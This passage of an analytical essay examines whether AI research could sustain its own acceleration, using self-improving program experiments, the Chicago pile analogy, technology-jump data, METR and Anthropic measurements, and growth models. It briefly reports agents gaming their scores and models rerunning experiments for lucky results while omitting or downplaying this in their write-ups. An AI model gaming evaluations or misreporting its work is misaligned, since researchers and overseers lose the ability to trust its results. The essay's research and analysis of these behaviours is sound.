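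Sunehag constructs a search program that meets the definition for several rounds. It sorts a catalogue as it searches, so later searches have fewer items to look through. This proves that a program can meet the definition, but not that any AI system does. The process also has a built-in limit. If an improvement takes 1,000 steps and every successful run needs at least one, successors can reduce that number at most 999 times. After that, they have to find larger improvements.

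Three recent experiments come close to this test. The first, *Hyperagents*, removed a restriction in the Darwin Gödel Machine, where a hand-written procedure decides what kind of change to ask for. In *Hyperagents*, the agent can edit that procedure. The researchers let the system evolve on two tasks, predicting which papers a conference would accept and designing rewards for training robots. They then held the evolved improver fixed and gave it 50 rounds on an unfamiliar task, grading answers to olympiad mathematics problems. It produced a grader that scored 0.63, while the best grader from the original improver typically scored zero.

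Part of this large gain came from learning the answer format, because the starting grader had scored zero for giving answers in the wrong one. Previous experience gave the improver a head start but did not clearly raise the score it eventually reached. When the researchers let both improvers keep evolving for 200 rounds, the one with experience reached 0.64 and the one without it reached 0.61, a difference that was not statistically significant.

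*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system that rewrites an agent that does AI research. Over eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The agent's score on hidden tests rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for an agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years. The comparison slightly overstates what the program achieved, because the program began with a cut-down version of the engineers' earlier work.

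Five of the seven accepted changes came in the first half of the run. On two of four outside benchmarks, the agent from round 47 did better than the final one, so some of the later gains may have been noise or specific to the tests used for selection. One addition, a rule meant to stop the agent from choosing a lucky result, changed none of its choices when the researchers replayed it. But the agents did not follow the pattern of EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic. In a separate set of tasks, the rate at which they gamed their scores fell from 55% to 32%.

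The engineers' agent did all the rewriting in that run, so the run didn't test whether the agent it produced was also better at improving agents. To test this, Srikanth and colleagues had the round-47 agent and the engineers' agent each improve the same starting agent in three runs of 50 rounds. The average final scores were 0.780 and 0.782. The new agent got close to its final score after about 20 rounds and the engineers' agent after about 40, which would count as a recursive gain by Sunehag's definition if it held up. With three noisy runs each, the researchers called the result inconclusive.

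Tan and colleagues' system, MetaRSI, has given the clearest positive result. It can change a model's training data, harness and weights, and after each long round of improvement another agent revises the instructions for choosing among these changes. *What Improves, Who Drives It* reports a controlled comparison with the same starting point and matched budgets. In the second round, the improver with revised instructions gained 7.2 points and the one with unrevised instructions gained 4.9. Their total gains over five rounds were 26.2 and 20.7 points.

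So the revised improver produced higher scores than the original, leaving aside the resources used to revise it, which the researchers counted separately. But the gain per round shrank with both improvers. The tests may explain some of this, since scores can't exceed 100 and the easiest tasks tend to be solved first.

### What stayed fixed

Each of these systems had a part that its own loop could not change. EURISKO depended on Lenat's language and judgement, and a compiler depended on the optimisations its engineers had written. AlphaGo Zero's rules and learning algorithm stayed fixed, as did the language models and tests used by the Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE². In MetaRSI, nothing revises the outermost agent.

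Sunehag gives a reason to doubt that a fixed outer part guarantees an early ceiling. A changing improvement procedure can always be stored as code and run by one fixed program that reads and executes it. Every self-modifying program therefore has a fixed outer part at some level, and some of those parts hardly restrict anything. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, both the Python language and the language model stayed fixed, but the model was a much tighter constraint.

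How far the systems improved also varied widely. The compiler improved once and then stopped. EURISKO won a human tournament with considerable human help, and the Darwin Gödel Machine roughly matched the best human-designed open-source coding agent. AlphaGo Zero far surpassed human players. Go's results are clear and easy to obtain, and the game also left plenty of room for improvement beyond human play.

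These systems are biased in both directions as a sample for a base rate. Cheap, reliable feedback made improvement easier than it would be in most research. Tan and colleagues found that 69% of 45 recent self-improving systems worked towards targets that a machine could check for free. On the other hand, most of the experiments ran for days or weeks on small budgets, often with a model that could not learn. AI companies replace their models every few months and increasingly use AI to build the replacements, so that larger loop is not permanently limited by a frozen model, as many of these experiments were.

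## Nuclear fission and other sudden jumps in technology

Most self-improving programs have levelled off after modest gains. Before December 1942, physicists trying to start a self-sustaining nuclear reaction had seen the reaction level off in every stack of uranium and graphite they built. Then a team in Chicago built a larger stack, and its reaction kept growing until they shut it down. Anyone judging only by the earlier stacks would have expected this reaction to level off too, which makes fission the main counterexample to forecasting from precedent.

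### The multiplication factor

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases energy and, on average, between two and three new neutrons. Some of these escape and some disappear into other materials, but others split more nuclei. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that go on to cause another. If 1,000 nuclei split in one generation, then 1,000 × kⁿ split *n* generations later:

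| k | Fissions after 1,000 generations | Fissions after 10,000 generations | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9994 | 549 | 2 | dies out |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | stays constant |
| 1.0006 | 1,822 | about 403,000 | keeps growing |

After one generation, the top and bottom rows differ by about one fission in 1,000. The difference matters because it compounds over later generations, with the number of fissions growing if the multiplication factor is above 1 and shrinking if it is below 1.

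A real stack, or "pile", always has some fission, because a few uranium nuclei split on their own. If these supply *S* neutrons per generation, the number per generation settles at S/(1 − k), which is ten times *S* when *k* is 0.9 and a thousand times *S* when *k* is 0.999. As *k* rises towards 1, the activity levels off at higher and higher values, and when *k* reaches 1 it keeps growing.

The value of *k* determines whether a reaction grows, but its speed also depends on how long each generation takes. When *k* is 1.0006, doubling takes about 1,155 generations. Fermi (1952) reports in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* that this took roughly a minute in the Chicago pile. The doubling was this slow because about 1% of the neutrons emerge late, some by as much as a minute. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 history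 of the project, explains that this delay gave the controls time to act. In models of AI, Ord's generation time likewise affects the speed of growth.

When *k* is constant, growth is exponential, so *b* in the general growth equation is zero. Fission is therefore a precedent for a loop crossing from decline into growth, but not for a growth rate that keeps rising.

### Expectations before the Chicago pile

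In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". According to Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he was discussing reactions triggered by a beam of protons. He was right about that process. One collision could release more energy than its proton carried, but the beam as a whole used far more energy than the collisions released. The collisions also did not cause further collisions, so there was no self-reinforcing loop.

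The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford realized neutrons might release nuclear energy, but played down the prospect because he feared a terrible new weapon.

The remark bothered the physicist Leo Szilard. Later that year, he thought of a chain reaction while waiting at a London traffic light, according to a commenter on Backreaction who recounts the story from Richard Rhodes's *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. Neutrons carry no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel them. An element that released two neutrons for each one it absorbed could keep a reaction going. Szilard didn't yet know of such an element, but uranium is one, and Enrico Fermi split it in his Rome laboratory the next year without realising it.

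Physicists first recognised fission in the winter of 1938–39, after Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium, an element with about half uranium's mass, in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. By April 1939, teams led by Szilard and Fermi had published measurements showing that splitting uranium released extra neutrons. A chain reaction seemed possible, but the U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982) notes that nobody knew whether *k*, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, could exceed 1 in practice, because impurities absorbed so many neutrons.

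Before nuclear weapons, the best explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. Someone extending the earlier trend in 1940 would have expected explosives that powerful to be thousands of years away.

Physicists did have warning from their measurements of *k*. Smyth reports that the main supply of uranium oxide available at the end of 1941 gave a value of about 0.87. Purer material raised it to 0.98 by May 1942, and a test in July gave 1.007. These figures are for an imaginary pile so large that no neutrons escape, so the physicists still had to build one big enough. But they had good evidence that the Chicago pile could work five months before it ran.

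Fermi's team measured the pile's activity as it grew. The reading was 42 counts a minute at layer 15, 470 at layer 36 and 12,400 at layer 54. The team could not locate the threshold from these readings alone, so Fermi divided the square of the pile's effective radius by each one. In theory, this ratio would fall to zero at the threshold. It fell from 390 to 149 to 9.5, pointing to a threshold at about layer 56. The team stopped at layer 57.

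On 2 December, Fermi's team pulled out a neutron-absorbing control rod in stages. Each time, Fermi correctly predicted where the activity would level off. In the afternoon he told a colleague that it would not level off after the next pull, and he was right.

The earlier estimates of *k* for the pile's materials were about 0.003 or 0.004 too low. That error is at least five times the margin by which the finished pile's *k* exceeded 1, so Fermi could not have told from the estimates alone whether a pile of exactly 57 layers would reach the threshold. He also needed readings from the growing pile. Even so, the Manhattan Project was confident enough to negotiate for a $350 million plant based on the same principle before the pile had run.

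### Yudkowsky's analogy

In a 2008 debate with Hanson, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Yudkowsky compared self-improving AI to the Chicago pile. He pointed out that someone who expected the pile to behave much the same with 57 layers as with 56 would have put the University of Chicago in danger. He then suggested thinking of a self-improving AI as having its own multiplication factor, the average number of further improvements that each improvement makes possible.

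On this view, a long record of AI that improves itself only slightly is weak evidence of safety, because a nuclear pile just below the threshold also shows no runaway reaction. Yudkowsky added that an AI could cross the threshold without any clever new idea. If it suddenly gained access to far more computers, each improvement to its code would have a larger effect, just as adding uranium gives every neutron more chances to cause a fission.

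Physicists measured *k* for fission beforehand, whereas AI researchers have nothing as exact. Yudkowsky conceded much of this. He noted that neutrons are all alike, but an AI cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, and discoveries have no common unit. He did not expect a self-improving AI to grow at a smooth, calculable rate. Economists have since estimated whether AI's feedback loop is above its threshold, but their answers depend on the model they use.

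Because ideas differ from neutrons, a factor above 1 would also not be enough by itself to show that AI progress will keep accelerating. Suppose 100 improvements lead to 150 more, a factor of 1.5, and the factor then drops by 0.1 each round as the easy ideas run out. The number of improvements per round peaks at about 360, less than four times the initial number, and then shrinks. A measurement of AI's factor today would therefore have to come with evidence about how quickly the factor changes.

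Hanson's own historical case was the engineer Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, decades before most people used them. But its tools didn't make it radically more productive, even at improving tools, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users, which a small team cannot supply however good its main idea. In Yudkowsky's terms, the team's own factor was below 1. This is a good argument against expecting one small group to race ahead, but a weaker one against a feedback loop that runs through a whole industry.

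Yudkowsky also argued that a self-improving AI would probably either fizzle out or explode, because slow, steady growth would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. The pile weakens this argument, because its operators could hold the reaction almost constant by moving a rod a centimetre or two now and then. Power reactors likewise run with *k* extremely close to 1 most of the time. A balance that is unlikely to arise by chance can last for years if someone keeps correcting it. Chipmakers did something similar when they raised research spending to keep Moore's law on schedule. But nobody has shown that people could regulate an AI loop this way, particularly if each round were short.

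Every chain reaction eventually ends, when the fuel runs low, the material disperses or someone inserts the control rods. On 2 December the safety rods stopped the Chicago pile at about half a watt. Ten days later the team ran it at 200 watts, and went no higher because of the radiation outside the building. A large modern power reactor produces about three billion watts of heat. All three reactions met a limit, but we can't infer from that alone how far each of them went first.

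### How often technologies jump

Fission is one case, chosen because it was dramatic. To estimate how common sudden jumps are, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for them in 38 technological trends.

The group measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate:

jump = (progress made ÷ previous progress per year) − years since the last data point

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that had been rising by two units a year and then went from 600 to 800 in five years. At the old rate, that increase would have taken 100 years, so the jump put the quantity 95 years ahead of the trend. Korzekwa's *Description vs simulated prediction* (2020) gives a real case. The record span for suspension bridges grew by 3.8 metres a year from 1826 to 1929, and in 1931 the George Washington Bridge beat the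 record by more than 500 metres. That increase would have taken over 130 years at the old rate.

The researchers counted jumps of more than ten years, and called those of at least 100 years large. They called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the break to stand out. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, lists 88 jumps, of which 39 were large and 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 came from ten events:

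- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War
- the intercontinental ballistic missile
- a superconductor that worked at unusually high temperatures

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that 32% of the trends had at least one large, robust jump, and that these jumps supplied 14% of all the progress in an average trend. But many of the records cover centuries or millennia, and the average rate was only about 0.1% a year, or roughly 1% per decade. The relevant figure for whether AI will jump in the next ten years is 1%, not 32%.

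Even these rates are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers went looking for jumps. They asked for suggestions online, searched for images of abrupt graphs and, as Discover reported, offered $50 to $500 for strong examples. AI Impacts therefore treats its results as a loose upper bound.

Nuño Sempere's *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020) tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that wasn't compiled with jumps in mind. Sempere judged that 12 of them, or 24%, had seen a big jump. Assuming that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test gives four in 50, which Sempere rounded up to about 10%. The yearly rate was again about 0.1%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sempere relied mostly on Wikipedia articles and guessed the one-third figure. The guess has some support, since AI Impacts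 had already studied eight of the 50 technologies and found jumps in three.

Whether a technology shows a sudden jump depends on the measure and on the trend used for comparison. Nuclear weapons represented about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate in energy per unit of weight, but AI Impacts found no clear jump in energy per dollar. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but only 11 to 13 years ahead of the hyperbolic trend in warship size, which would have reached infinity in the late 1860s.

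Measuring jumps in years creates a more serious problem for AI. The leap to nuclear weapons was about 11 doublings, and it counts as thousands of years because explosives had improved so slowly. Forethought estimated that effective training compute doubles every three months. At that rate, 11 doublings take less than three years, so AI Impacts would not count a leap of the same size in effective training compute as even a moderate jump. A large jump would require 400 doublings at once, which is physically impossible. The same problem limits what we can learn from the two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, neither of which jumped by more than ten years.

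Some of the jumps came from steady progress in something else. Aeroplanes got faster year by year after 1903, but they could not set a record for crossing the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles. When it did, in 1919, the record speed roughly quadrupled. Someone could have foreseen this jump by following the range and speed of aeroplanes, but not by following only the speed of Atlantic crossings. Similarly, in fission, *k* rose fairly steadily from 0.87 to 1.007 while the record for explosives barely moved.

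Progress after a jump varied. Within about a century of the Pyramid of Djoser, builders had made much taller pyramids, but then nobody exceeded the tallest for almost 4,000 years. After the new superconductor, the record temperature rose about 14 times as fast as before. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a jump.

*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, from AI Impacts, considers AI that could match people at most intellectual work. It puts the default chance of a large jump quite low and finds the arguments for treating AI as an exception uncompelling, "but not decisively so". That is a reasonable starting point for judging whether AI capability will leap in a single step, but it is less useful for takeoff, because a self-improving loop could take AI far beyond human researchers within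 a year through many small steps. Of the ten events behind the large, robust jumps, only nuclear weapons depended on a self-reinforcing reaction, and one case is too few to show how often self-reinforcing loops cross a threshold.

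## What has been measured in AI research since 2025

Since 2025, AI companies and outside researchers have measured several parts of the feedback loop in AI research, including how long a task AI can finish and how quickly new models improve. They cannot measure the loop as exactly as Fermi's team measured the Chicago pile.

### How long a task AI can complete

The best-known measure is the time horizon, devised at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines it as the length of task that an AI completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. An AI usually finishes a two-hour task in less than two hours, and a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that it can work alone for that long.

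METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt does not dominate. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, each AI model attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to task length. In simple notation:

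probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon and *s* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and *s* is 1, the model completes 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. Real results vary more between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

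For models released between 2019 and early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) repeated the calculation in January with a larger set of tasks and got 196 days (about six and a half months). Recent progress has been faster, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a doubling time of roughly four months.

Anthropic illustrates the trend with three of its models, released about a year apart. Their horizons were four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half in 2025 and 12 hours in 2026, which is four and a half doublings in the first year and three in the second. The 2026 figure is too uncertain to show that growth slowed. METR's confidence interval for that model, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, so the second year could have brought fewer than two doublings or more than five.

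The interval is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. METR needs failures to estimate where the success rate drops to half, and the newest models failed very few tasks. In May 2026 METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

A 50% success rate is also too low for most work, but METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, with almost no errors in the tasks themselves.

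Another criticism, made in *How to game the METR plot*, is that the fitted curve almost guarantees a straight line on METR's logarithmic chart, because each additional task a model solves multiplies its horizon by a similar amount. Models are completing longer tasks, but the exponential shape of the trend may partly reflect how METR spaced the lengths of its tasks.

METR's human times come from contractors who are new to each project, so the times probably overstate how long an expert who knew the project would need. The tasks are also tidier than most work, with instructions that leave little out and answers a computer can check. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

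In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements, adding much longer tasks and some open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker where success depended on judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

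### What the companies report about themselves

The time horizon comes from tasks set up for testing. Anthropic and OpenAI can also observe AI at work on real research, though they choose what to publish. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 report from the Anthropic Institute, a part of the company, gives these figures:

| Measure | Earlier | Later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code written by Claude | a few percent, before February 2025 | over 80%, May 2026 | the method of attributing code has gaps |
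| Code merged per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times that, second quarter of 2026 | counts lines, whatever their quality |
| Speed-up of a small training program | 3-fold, May 2025 | 52-fold, April 2026 | depends on how slow the original program is |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 | another copy of Claude judges success |
| Claude's next research step beats the researcher's | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 | uses only moments when the researcher went off course |

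"Merged" code is code that engineers have accepted into the company's main codebase. For comparison with the training-program test, a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the same program four times faster. Anthropic warns against reading the 52-fold figure as a speed-up of real training.

For the last row, Anthropic picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, so Claude's suggestions were compared with weak choices. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is evidence of improvement, but it doesn't show that Claude has better research judgement than the staff.

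In one experiment, Claude agents tried to close the performance gap between an AI model trained with a weaker model's supervision and the same model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of total running time and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

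In March 2026, Anthropic also asked 130 research staff how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, but the company suspects the true figure was lower. METR (2026) had objected to a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report, partly because it had few participants and because people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up.

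Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. Unlike measures of output, this estimate concerns who directs the work. It relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which could rate work as led by AI even when a person had made the only important decision.

OpenAI and Google have both published data on the length of research tasks that AI completes inside their companies. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared these lengths, or horizons, with the METR-style horizons expected from the same models' benchmark scores. At an 80% success rate, the expected horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

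A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress at one doubling every four months. Part of the gap may come from how task length is measured. A company that times tasks by its own experienced staff would record shorter times for the same work than METR would with its contractors. That can't explain why the gap grew. The growth fits better with METR's finding that messy tasks are harder for AI.

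### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026 METR published a detailed study of Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks interviewing about 15 Anthropic employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR this access and free use of its models, but METR took no payment.

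METR's main public evidence is an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into a single scale. METR compared how fast the index rose after October 2025 with how fast it had risen between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Calculation | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
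| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The main estimate is that Anthropic made roughly two years' worth of progress, at its earlier rate, in one year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a previous estimate was about 1.7 times the earlier rate, and that adding the newest internal models raised it to 1.9. Based on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at the earlier rate.

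The lower figure for all developers has at least two possible explanations. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

The amount of progress that one point represents may also vary along an index of this kind. Suppose the index rises from 100 to 110 in one year and from 110 to 130 in the next. The pace has doubled only if ten points represent the same amount of progress at both levels. Benchmarks are better at showing which of two models is stronger than how much stronger it is. Scores on several of Anthropic's benchmarks were also close to the maximum, and all of its benchmarks test well-specified tasks.

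METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the initial rise in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help its competitors. The redactions cover the analysis of bottlenecks and the estimates of algorithmic progress, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will last. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between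 safety and capabilities.

The redacted evidence is not necessarily weaker than the public evidence. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In this case, the public wording suggested slower progress than the private figures did.

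### Eight times the code, twice the progress

Most of the gap between the eightfold rise in code and the twofold rise in the pace of progress comes from the steps between writing code and improving a model. The dates of the two figures also differ slightly.

The amount of code can grow faster than the amount of useful work. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years, so without AI nobody would have done it. Work like this adds many lines of code, but people had left it undone because other things mattered more.

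Coding is only part of a researcher's work. If it takes 40% of the week and becomes eight times faster, the same week's work takes 65% as long, a speed-up of only about 1.5 times. The other tasks then limit the pace, and Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

Estimates of the overall gain per researcher vary. Kwa (2026) calculates that if each line of code is worth as much as before, eight times as much code implies a more than twofold gain from coding agents alone. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold gain as AI helping Anthropic as much as making its technical staff four times faster at all their work, including meetings and thinking. The post describes a gain of that size as very unlikely.

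Making researchers faster doesn't speed up model progress by the same factor, because models improve through both better algorithms and more computing power for training. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's result to the speed-up it would require. If algorithms and computing power had each supplied half of earlier progress, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast for models to improve twice as fast.

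Better algorithms require both researchers and computers for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so progress in algorithms rises with the square root of researchers' speed. Tripling that progress would take researchers working nine times as fast. She gives a range of four to nine because it is uncertain how much of the acceleration AI caused. She raises this to about ten because easy discoveries run out sooner when research moves faster.

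By this arithmetic, it is surprising that progress doubled at all. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up, close to her figure of ten. That agreement is weak support, because her figure rests on assumed proportions and self-reports of this kind have proved unreliable. If experiments that use little computing power matter more than she assumes, a smaller speed-up among researchers would be enough to double progress.

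### Inventing a training method

Most of these figures concern work on goals that people had already set. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested whether models could develop and carry out a worthwhile research idea. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) chose a recent training method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. They looked for models trained before the paper on that method came out and asked them to invent a method that would beat a strong existing one.

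GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. It also made training much slower, and when Owen and Bye corrected for that, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Fable 5 and Sol both reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 called this fishing for better results in its working notes but barely mentioned it in its write-up, and Sol left it out of its write-up. A company using such agents would need researchers to check the results, which would cancel some of the time saved.

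Newer models had probably seen the paper in training but still fell short of it. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding the published method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild the method but gave up after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short, even when given the text of the paper. A lack of ideas can't explain these results, so the models also had difficulty carrying out ideas.

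The test covers one method, and it sets a high standard because Epoch AI picked a published idea, and researchers publish the ideas that work. Most human attempts to invent a training method would also fail to match it. That may be why the agents looked so much better in Anthropic's experiment, where they competed with a week's work by two people. Still, the result shows that neither model could replace a successful research team on this problem.

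Later models are stronger, but METR (2026) saw a similar pattern in one of them, Claude Mythos 5.2. After testing it in September, METR judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

### Naam's reading of the data

In September 2026, before METR's assessment appeared, Naam argued that the available data showed no runaway acceleration. He pointed out that companies were using exponentially more resources to keep up the pace, as chipmakers had done, and that large gains on benchmarks translated into much smaller gains in real research. He acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be next. His reading of the trends does not depend on the feedback model behind his estimate of the loop's strength.

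METR's result counts against the claim that there is no acceleration at all, and less strongly against the claim that there is no runaway acceleration. METR compared the average pace in two periods, so it measured a single change. Progress that doubled in speed in late 2025 and then held steady would produce that result, and so would progress that is still speeding up. Distinguishing between them requires at least a third period, or monthly data more precise than the public index provides.

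Naam suggests that better AI may be needed just to maintain the pace of progress, and sees this as a reason to expect no explosion. Cotra similarly calculates that AI's help has to keep growing for progress to stay at double its old speed, but thinks it is growing fast enough to push progress beyond that speed.

### Trends and causes

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". As Cotra summarises it, progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much, and AI must also plausibly be the reason.

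METR's figure of 1.9, the doubling of the time horizon, the rise in code per engineer and the slower growth of OpenAI's internal horizon are all trends. Epoch AI's results cover two models on one task, so they do not establish a trend in either direction.

METR estimates that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Ruling out faster growth in training compute removes one alternative explanation, but people may have had the same good ideas without AI, or progress may have been unusually slow before October 2025. Nobody can rerun Anthropic's year without Claude to check. Naam's view that progress takes more resources because it is getting harder also has an alternative explanation, since spending would rise in the same way if investors offered more money and companies found less productive uses for it.

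METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small randomised pilot. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, and METR randomly assigned each of them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the assignment was random, the better model is the likely reason for the difference. The pilot covers a single task with an easily measured goal, and it compares two AI models, so it doesn't estimate how much faster either makes people than working without AI.

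## Models of whether AI research can sustain its own acceleration

Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before, but no one can tell from that trend alone whether the pace will keep rising. A forecast needs a mechanism, and in particular an estimate of how much each improvement in AI speeds up the search for the next one. Most published estimates use versions of a model that economists built to explain technological progress in general.

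### The standard model

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use an imaginary laboratory to introduce the idea that AI research could sustain its own acceleration. The laboratory's computers can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same computers to run two researchers. The easiest ideas have now been used, so the next doubling of efficiency takes three papers, but two researchers finish those in a month and a half. If every doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, it takes three-quarters as long, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight months.

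Suppose instead that the doublings take two papers, then six, then 18. They last two months, three months and four and a half months, so progress slows. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up only if the work needed for each doubling grows more slowly than the workforce.

The usual equation for this comes from a 1995 growth model by the economist Charles Jones:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

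Here *A* is software quality, *L* is research effort, and δ sets the overall pace. One measure of *A* is how little computation a company needs to train a model to a fixed standard. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the computation needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

The exponent λ allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then once the software is four times as good, the same researchers improve it at half the percentage rate.

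While people do the research, steady progress requires L^λ to grow as fast as A^β. Each doubling of research effort then brings λ/β doublings of software quality, and this ratio is called the returns to research, *r*. The figure of 5 that Bloom and his co-authors' data imply for chips is an estimate of *r* with λ set to 1.

Once AI does the research, *L* depends on *A*. On a fixed set of computers, software that needs half as much computing power lets twice as many AI researchers run, so research effort grows in proportion to software quality:

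dA/dt ∝ A^λ · A^(1−β) = A^(1+λ−β)

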